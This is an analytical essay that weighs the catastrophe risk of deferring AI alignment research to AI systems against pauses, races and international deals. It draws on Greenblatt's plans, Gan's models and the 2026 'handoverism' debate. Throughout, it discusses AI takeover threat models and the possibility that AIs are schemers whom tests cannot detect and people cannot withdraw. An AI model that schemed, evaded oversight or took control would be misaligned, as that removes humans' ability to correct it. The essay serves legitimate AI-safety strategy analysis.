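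The example keeps the risk of deferring at 30 per cent so that only the baseline changes. In reality, the cooperation that makes a pause possible would make deferring safer too. If cooperation cut that risk to 20 per cent, the 20-year pause would be no safer than deferring.

### How likely a good start has to be

Redwood Research's essay on deferring tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent after a good start with about a month of lead. If the chance is exactly 90 per cent and a bad start always ends in catastrophe, the total risk of 30 per cent implies a 78 per cent chance of a good start, since 0.78 × 0.9 is about 0.7.

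A decision-maker therefore needs a different chance of a good start for each baseline. Matching a pause with a 20 per cent risk would take an 89 per cent chance, while matching rivals who carry a 45 per cent risk would take only 61 per cent. A developer might reasonably believe it had reached 61 per cent after a few months of testing. Justifying 89 per cent would be much harder, because the start isn't good if the AIs are schemers, and tests can't easily rule that out.

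The 90 per cent also depends on how much extra work the AIs must do to keep each new generation trustworthy. Greenblatt and Stastny call this the "deference-goodness tax" and measure it against the work of making AIs more capable. They think it could be anywhere from negligible to ten times the capability work. They expect it to fall over time, because safety research probably gains more than capability research from additional thinking and less from additional computing power. If the tax stayed high while a rival was a month behind, the AIs would have to slow the rival down or accept more risk, and 90 per cent would look optimistic.

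### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

The best-known published figures come from Greenblatt's five plans of October 2025. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E as political will and lead time shrink.

Most of these plans include deferring to AI. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its months of lead to prepare a rapid handoff that may be "janky". Under Plan D, a small team inside a company gets what research it can from the AIs and prepares for a plausibly safe handoff. The figures therefore show the risk of deferring in different worlds, not how much of that risk people would avoid by refusing to defer.

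How much risk deferring adds depends on what else people could do in each world. A 75 per cent risk under Plan E would be 55 percentage points higher than the risk of the 20-year pause in the worked example. But almost nobody tries to reduce the risk under Plan E, so nobody could arrange such a pause. A company that refused to defer would probably lose the lead to an equally careless developer. If that developer also carried a 75 per cent risk, deferring would add no risk, even though it would be far more dangerous than deferring under Plan A.

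Greenblatt concludes that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D. That makes sense if a long international slowdown is unlikely. This advice is about making a hurried handoff less dangerous, so it doesn't settle whether governments that could get a slowdown should prefer one.

### Plan A, and an attempt at Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A resembles Greenblatt's, with international cooperation and about ten years. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 7 per cent. The two figures may not cover exactly the same outcomes, since Greenblatt's includes only takeover by AIs. Kokotajlo compared the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" but considers every alternative worse.

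Both figures cover a whole plan, so each can be used directly as R(baseline). If deferring now carried a 30 per cent risk, it would add 15 percentage points compared with Kokotajlo's figure and 23 compared with Greenblatt's.

But a government can't adopt Plan A on its own, because China also has to agree. Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. If failing to get a deal meant a 50 per cent risk, trying for Plan A would carry a total risk of 43 per cent at the upper end of that range and 48 per cent at the lower end. Deferring, with a 30 per cent risk, would then look much better.

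This changes if the government can still defer after the talks fail. If deferring then carries a 30 per cent risk, the total risk of attempting a deal is 27 per cent when the chance of success is 20 per cent, and about 29 per cent when it is 5 per cent. Both are slightly lower than the risk of deferring at once, so an attempt that uses up no lead time is worth making even if it will probably fail. The advantage could easily disappear if the talks use up the months a company needs for testing. The 5 to 20 per cent range is a forecast of whether a deal will happen, and a government determined to get one would have a better chance.

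Kokotajlo also explained why the risk might be higher if the deal collapsed than it is in today's race. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so developers who resumed racing might have ten or even a hundred times as much and would move faster. He proposed that the partners destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would return the race to roughly its earlier speed.

In the worked example, the risk after a collapse is 50 per cent. If faster progress raised it to 70 per cent, the overall risk of the 20-year pause would rise from 20 per cent to 26 per cent. If the remedy lowered it to 40 per cent, even a pause with a 70 per cent chance of collapse would have an overall risk of only 31 per cent, about the same as deferring now. A clause on what happens to the data centres could therefore matter almost as much as making the deal last.

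### One model applied to several alternatives

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a single economic model to compare three options: racing, a pause by one country, and a pause by both. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments and describes them as a scenario, not as estimates.

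In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. Most of this reduction comes from the assumption that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

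A pause by the leader alone does almost as well as a pause by both because the follower needs the full 12 months to catch up. At first, the follower gets about 81 per cent of its progress by picking up methods from the leader, but it has less left to pick up as it gets closer. The leader is therefore still level or ahead when it resumes. The developer in the worked example, by contrast, stops for good, and its rivals carry a 45 per cent risk. A company whose nearest competitor is weeks behind also couldn't wait 12 months without falling behind.

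With a 24-month pause by both countries, Gan estimates the risk at 7 per cent if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other, for example by some defensive intervention. The estimate rises to 79 per cent if the follower carries on to the same level with weaker safety research.

Arguments for deferring also depend on whether aligned AIs can stop a careless rival. If they can, a careful handoff protects everyone. If they can't, R(defer) has to include the whole risk from the rival's AIs, and the 30 per cent in the worked example might be far too low.

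Gan's model also shows how a pause could collapse. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed, the less time it would need to reach the frozen frontier. That time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so both have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. This extends to 25.5 months if both countries also match their safety research, or to 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved instead.

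Taken literally, this would rule out a 20-year pause. If collapse were certain, the pause in the worked example would carry a risk of about 50 per cent, and deferring would lower that by 20 percentage points. But Gan chose the monitoring cost and the value of winning for illustration. An agreement that also restricted the supply of chips would slow the growth that shortens the response time. The model gives a good reason to expect the chance of collapse to rise each year, whereas the 3.6 per cent figure from nuclear treaties is constant.

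### The risk of waiting from sources other than AI

Estimates of outside risk are scarce and rough. Carlsmith puts the risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. The commenter who guessed that a few hundred more years without superintelligence would probably end in disaster implied a higher rate, since a 50 per cent chance over 300 years is about 0.23 per cent a year. The 1 per cent rate in the table's third row is a stress test that nobody has proposed as an estimate.

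| Yearly outside risk | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | Total risk of the 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Carlsmith) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 0.23% (from the commenter's guess) | 2.3% | 4.5% | 10.9% | 22% |
| 1% (stress test) | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 33% |

On either estimate, outside risk barely affects the choice over 10 or 20 years. It would have to reach about 0.76 per cent a year, more than seven times Carlsmith's figure, for the 20-year pause to be as risky as deferring now. Over 50 years it matters more, and on the commenter's guess it would be a substantial drawback of relying on human-speed research.

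The risk from causes other than AI may also grow during a delay. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, lists engineered pandemics and nuclear war alongside slower problems such as collapsing fertility and worsening politics. He expects these dangers to rise while the danger from AI falls, until waiting longer does more harm than good. He doesn't give a rate for any of them, and a yearly chance of catastrophe doesn't describe falling fertility well because its harm is gradual.

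A baseline in which capable AIs stay in use also carries the risk of operating them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates this risk, which builds up every month, from the risk of building a stronger AI. Pausing development removes only the second risk. Plan A holds its AIs at the level of top human experts for about five years. If these AIs had a 0.1 per cent chance each month of causing a catastrophe, the total risk over five years would be about 6 per cent, more than ten times Carlsmith's figure for the outside risk.

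Governments might tolerate a much higher rate. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests capping the risk that companies take, for example at less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would incur a risk of about 11 per cent. If three companies did so, and their risks were independent, the total would be 30 per cent, the same as the risk of deferring in the worked example. Such a cap might suit a transition of a year or so, when the danger would otherwise be far greater, but a ten-year arrangement would need a much lower one.

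### Counting ordinary deaths

All these comparisons count only catastrophes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people now alive, who will die of old age and disease without superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

The worked example uses Carlsmith's estimate that the average person has about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying each year, which comes to about 14 per cent over 20 years. Combined with the other risks of the pause, that gives an average person alive today about a 31 per cent chance of dying or suffering the catastrophe. If safe superintelligence ended ordinary death immediately, deferring at a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe would be very slightly better for that person, although it would make catastrophe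 10 percentage points more likely.

That assumption is very strong. The figure for ordinary deaths may also be too low, because people alive today will get older and more of them will die each year. But Alexander expects AIs to cure various diseases during the slowdown in Plan A, which would reduce the number of deaths. The argument from ordinary deaths is therefore stronger against a freeze at today's capabilities than against Plan A. It also carries much less weight with anyone who thinks losing all future generations would be far worse than the deaths of people alive now.

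### Evidence and judgment

Some of the inputs rest on data. Death rates are well measured, and the number of alignment researchers is roughly known. Epoch AI's index gives reasonable evidence about how long leads last, at least for released models. The estimate of how likely an agreement is to collapse has a little historical support, from only two nuclear arrangements.

Carlsmith's estimate of the outside risk is a judgment. Pandemics and wars have a long record, but none has ended civilisation, so the record is only weak evidence of how likely one is to do so. The estimates of risk after a collapse, after an orderly end and after deferring are also judgments, as are Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's totals, because nobody has observed any of these situations.

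The inputs with the weakest evidence also affect the result most. In the 20-year pause example, doubling the outside risk changes the added risk of deferring by less than 2 points. Raising the chance of collapse by 10 points changes it by more than 4 points. Raising the risk after an orderly end from 5 to 15 per cent changes it by 7 points, and a 10-point error in the risk of deferring changes it by 10 points.

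The risk after an orderly end depends on how much safety researchers achieve during the wait. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Gan estimates this from an AI Futures Project judgment that requiring safety cases, with outside assessors and a cap on risk, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. This implies that a company devoting all its computing power to safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months.

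In Gan's scenario, the most advanced AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit allows if nobody did safety research. To get below the limit, safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and a delay of 12 is permitted. If it devoted its computing to safety first and then developed at full speed, it could cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule could meet both the limit and the deadline.

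Someone who believed that would expect a short pause to achieve much less. They would need either to wait longer, giving the pause more chances to collapse, or to accept a higher risk when it ended. They would also have reason to raise their estimate of the risk from deferring, since the AIs would have to solve the same problem in whatever lead time was left. The AIs might do the research much faster than people, but that is also a judgment.

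## Which baseline published arguments assume

People who argue about deferring to AI rarely give a probability for each option. They write that deferring is the best option left, or that nobody should do it, and readers have to work out what they are comparing deferring with.

### Deferring as the least bad option

Greenblatt argues that deferring in a rush is probably the best option when a developer can't get more time. That condition rules out a long pause, so his baseline is a company that stops, or keeps checking everything, and is soon overtaken. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also gives lack of time as the usual reason for handing off.

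The conclusion holds only if the rushed handoff is safer than whatever the rival would do. In the worked example, the company would do better to let the rival overtake it if rushing added more than 15 percentage points to the risk of deferring. If the rival were equally careful and had more time left, the company should let it go first.

A government may still be able to gain time by restricting chips or negotiating, so Greenblatt's claim isn't an argument against a treaty, though people who drop his condition could easily use it as one. Somebody also has to judge whether more time is available, and a company that wants to stay ahead isn't a neutral judge.

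Kokotajlo's baseline is much vaguer. He acknowledged that people might hand off trust because the other options are worse, but he didn't specify those options. He also told Greenblatt, half-jokingly, that people should hold the line and not make this sound normal. Doing so could lower the risk, because developers who expect others to excuse a last-resort handoff have less reason to create better options.

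Refusing to defer in all circumstances would have to make a deal between governments much more likely to be justified on risk alone. Suppose that a deal carries a 20 per cent risk, deferring without a deal carries 30, and refusing without a deal carries 45. If companies are willing to defer as a last resort and the chance of a deal is 10 per cent, the total risk is 29 per cent. If they always refuse, the chance of a deal has to reach 64 per cent for the total risk to be as low. Opposing deference in public debate adds much less risk than always refusing, so Kokotajlo's reply makes more sense as advice about what to treat as normal than as a rule for a company with a week left.

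*AI 2040* asks critics to judge its plan, Plan A, against real alternatives. Its main stated baseline is a race to superintelligence. On Kokotajlo's figures, Plan A easily does better than that race, provided the governments reach a deal.

The request is fair only if it also applies to the plan's writers. They think Plan A probably won't happen, so they can't dismiss a critic who prefers the MIRI agreement just because that agreement is unlikely. Both plans have to be judged the same way, either as finished agreements or as attempts that may fail. If both are judged as finished agreements, Plan A's advantage is much less clear, since one of its co-authors thought that dismantling the chip factories might be as good or better.

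### What "handoverism" means

In autumn 2026, a broader argument began over whether AI companies plan to hand society over to AI, an idea critics called "handoverism". Alexander accepts the word and defends the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AIs should take over even at the expense of human interests. A handoverist puts human interests first but thinks aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them well.

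Alexander compares government to rubbish collection. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently if AIs provided order and coordination better than they do. He describes five versions of this idea, from weak to strong. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes his description of the strongest, in which people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI is fully aligned, and asks when most of humanity would have consented.

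Handing over government goes further than deferring to AI on alignment, and it usually comes later. A company might rely on AIs to design their successors while elected politicians still govern, and someone who opposes handing over government could accept that.

### Ball's argument from competition

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, set out his case in a Harvard lecture in October. The published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, carries a note that the views are his own. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AIs do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, all better than human competitors assisted by AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to step back. Once this happens across the economy, people have lost control of commerce without deciding to give it up.

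This could happen even if every AI were honest. Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously, if the machines valued them highly, or might lose all influence, but he objects to the end of human primacy in either case. The consensus in his title is a shared intuition that this outcome is "inevitable", as he put it in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He doesn't think people in the industry agree that it is good.

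*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports that Ball's main remedy was to stop creating the kinds of AI that could cause the problem. He suggested clearer limits on what AI systems may do, tighter control of information about AI and perhaps nationalising the industry. He preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive development underground.

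This baseline is incomplete. If competition is what pushes people out, any limit has to cover all the competitors, including foreign ones, but the magazine's writer only infers that the rules would probably be international. The lecture, as the magazine reports it, also left open how long the limits would last. Ball's claim that human primacy is worth defending doesn't depend on whom the limits cover or how long they last, but these details do affect whether an agreement between the American government and its own companies could defend it.

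Altman takes a similar position. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he rejects a gradual handover and says companies trying to prevent one must account for competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control. He also wants shared safety standards, which partly answers the question of what rivals would do, but he doesn't name a level of capability at which companies would stop.

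### Amodei's reply

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AIs. The report relied on unnamed sources and an old company slide containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the slide more fully, and the phrase appears there in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for a better world, so it is weak evidence of a plan. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often called for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

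Mills writes that supporters of handing over to AI point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. This comparison has an unusually good baseline, because human drivers have a known accident rate and cities can withdraw a bad system after a few crashes. An AI that designs its own successors has no such record, and if it is a schemer, people may be unable to withdraw it.

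Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He doubts the claim, which defenders of autocracy have made for millennia, that autocracy makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if it were true, he says, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

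He treats the automation of particular tasks as a separate matter and has mixed views on it. He suggests that limits may be needed on how autonomously AI builds its next generation, because it might improve faster than people can control. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but wants caution, because people may not be able to trust its work. He also accuses some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

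His argument about government holds against any baseline, because he would refuse even if rule by AI were the safest option, so a calculation like Greenblatt's can't refute it. But the argument doesn't settle whether AIs could take power if they chose to, which is the trust handoff. On alignment research he does argue from risk, and he describes something close to a checked assistant. He doesn't say what Anthropic would do if a less cautious rival were about to overtake it, which is when Greenblatt would defer.

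### "Then don't build it"

Some critics think the companies should be asking whether to build superintelligence at all. Zvi asks how people who build it could avoid handing power to it. If they can't avoid that without doing something even worse, he says, perhaps they shouldn't build it. He thinks Anthropic has no plan at all, so he doesn't accuse it of planning a handover. Obsolete argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology, and doubts that any public would vote for machines designed to replace its labour.

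Their case depends on whether powerful AI must end up in control. Ball's account of competition gives some reason to think so, while supporters of tool AI think people could have most of the benefits without AI being in control. Their case also depends on whether everyone stops building powerful AI or only one company does, since that company's rivals could still build it and hand over power.

Alexander criticized the one-company version under the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he defines it, companies, employees and countries worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their competitors do. He objects that SURA includes no plan for what to do if the race continues. In this debate he uses "Plan A" for any effort to get a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else, both broader than Greenblatt's labels. He supports trying for a pause, but expects it to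 fail and thinks a large share of good outcomes would come from careful companies that stayed in the race.

Zvi argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and should ideally tell others to stop too. Anyone who defends stopping as a way to reduce risk, and not only as a duty, also has to estimate how many rivals would stop.

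The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, adds that Alexander's Plan C and open racing are basically the same, since in both the self-described good side accelerates to get ahead of the bad one. The two differ later, because Alexander wants the leaders to spend their lead on safety and release their AI at the last possible moment. But while companies are accelerating, outsiders can't easily tell which of them will do this. A company's intentions should therefore count for less in R(defer) than a commitment that outsiders can check, such as a dated limit on capability.

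### Four recurring errors

1. **Comparing deferring with today's conditions continued.** Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". As Mills quotes it, his post names no alternative, so readers will probably imagine people staying in charge much as they are now. But Meta and its rivals are still building more capable AI, and those conditions will change even if nobody formally hands anything over. A short post can't specify a whole baseline, though a company's policy should.

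2. **Comparing the best version of one option with the worst of another.** Alexander's case for the weakest form of handover begins with would-be tyrants who no longer need soldiers or workers to obey them. He points out that defenders of freedom have to win every time, while a dictator has to win only once. On the other side he puts AIs that are aligned by definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding each year, and that an AI which could prevent all coups has a 20 per cent chance of being a schemer. Handing over is the riskier choice for about the first 45 years and the safer one after that. The comparison can go either way once both sides include their failures.

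3. **Changing the baseline midway.** An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that superintelligence can't be stopped and that he sees no option afterwards except rule by AI. He then added that this was much better than everyone dying. At first he compares handover with other ways of living with superintelligence, and finds none. Then he compares it with extinction, which is an outcome and could also follow from a handover to misaligned AIs. The second comparison makes handover look good without showing that people couldn't stop, or keep control. He was talking informally, but companies could make the same switch in a written plan.

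4. **Treating one company's refusal as everyone's.** Obsolete writes that Amodei, "more than perhaps anyone else", has decided for the rest of humanity that AI should be built. His decision to build certainly affected everyone, but it doesn't follow that a decision not to build would have protected them, because OpenAI and Google could have continued without him. The complaint about democratic consent survives this objection. A claim that Anthropic's withdrawal would prevent a handover would need evidence about what its rivals would do next.
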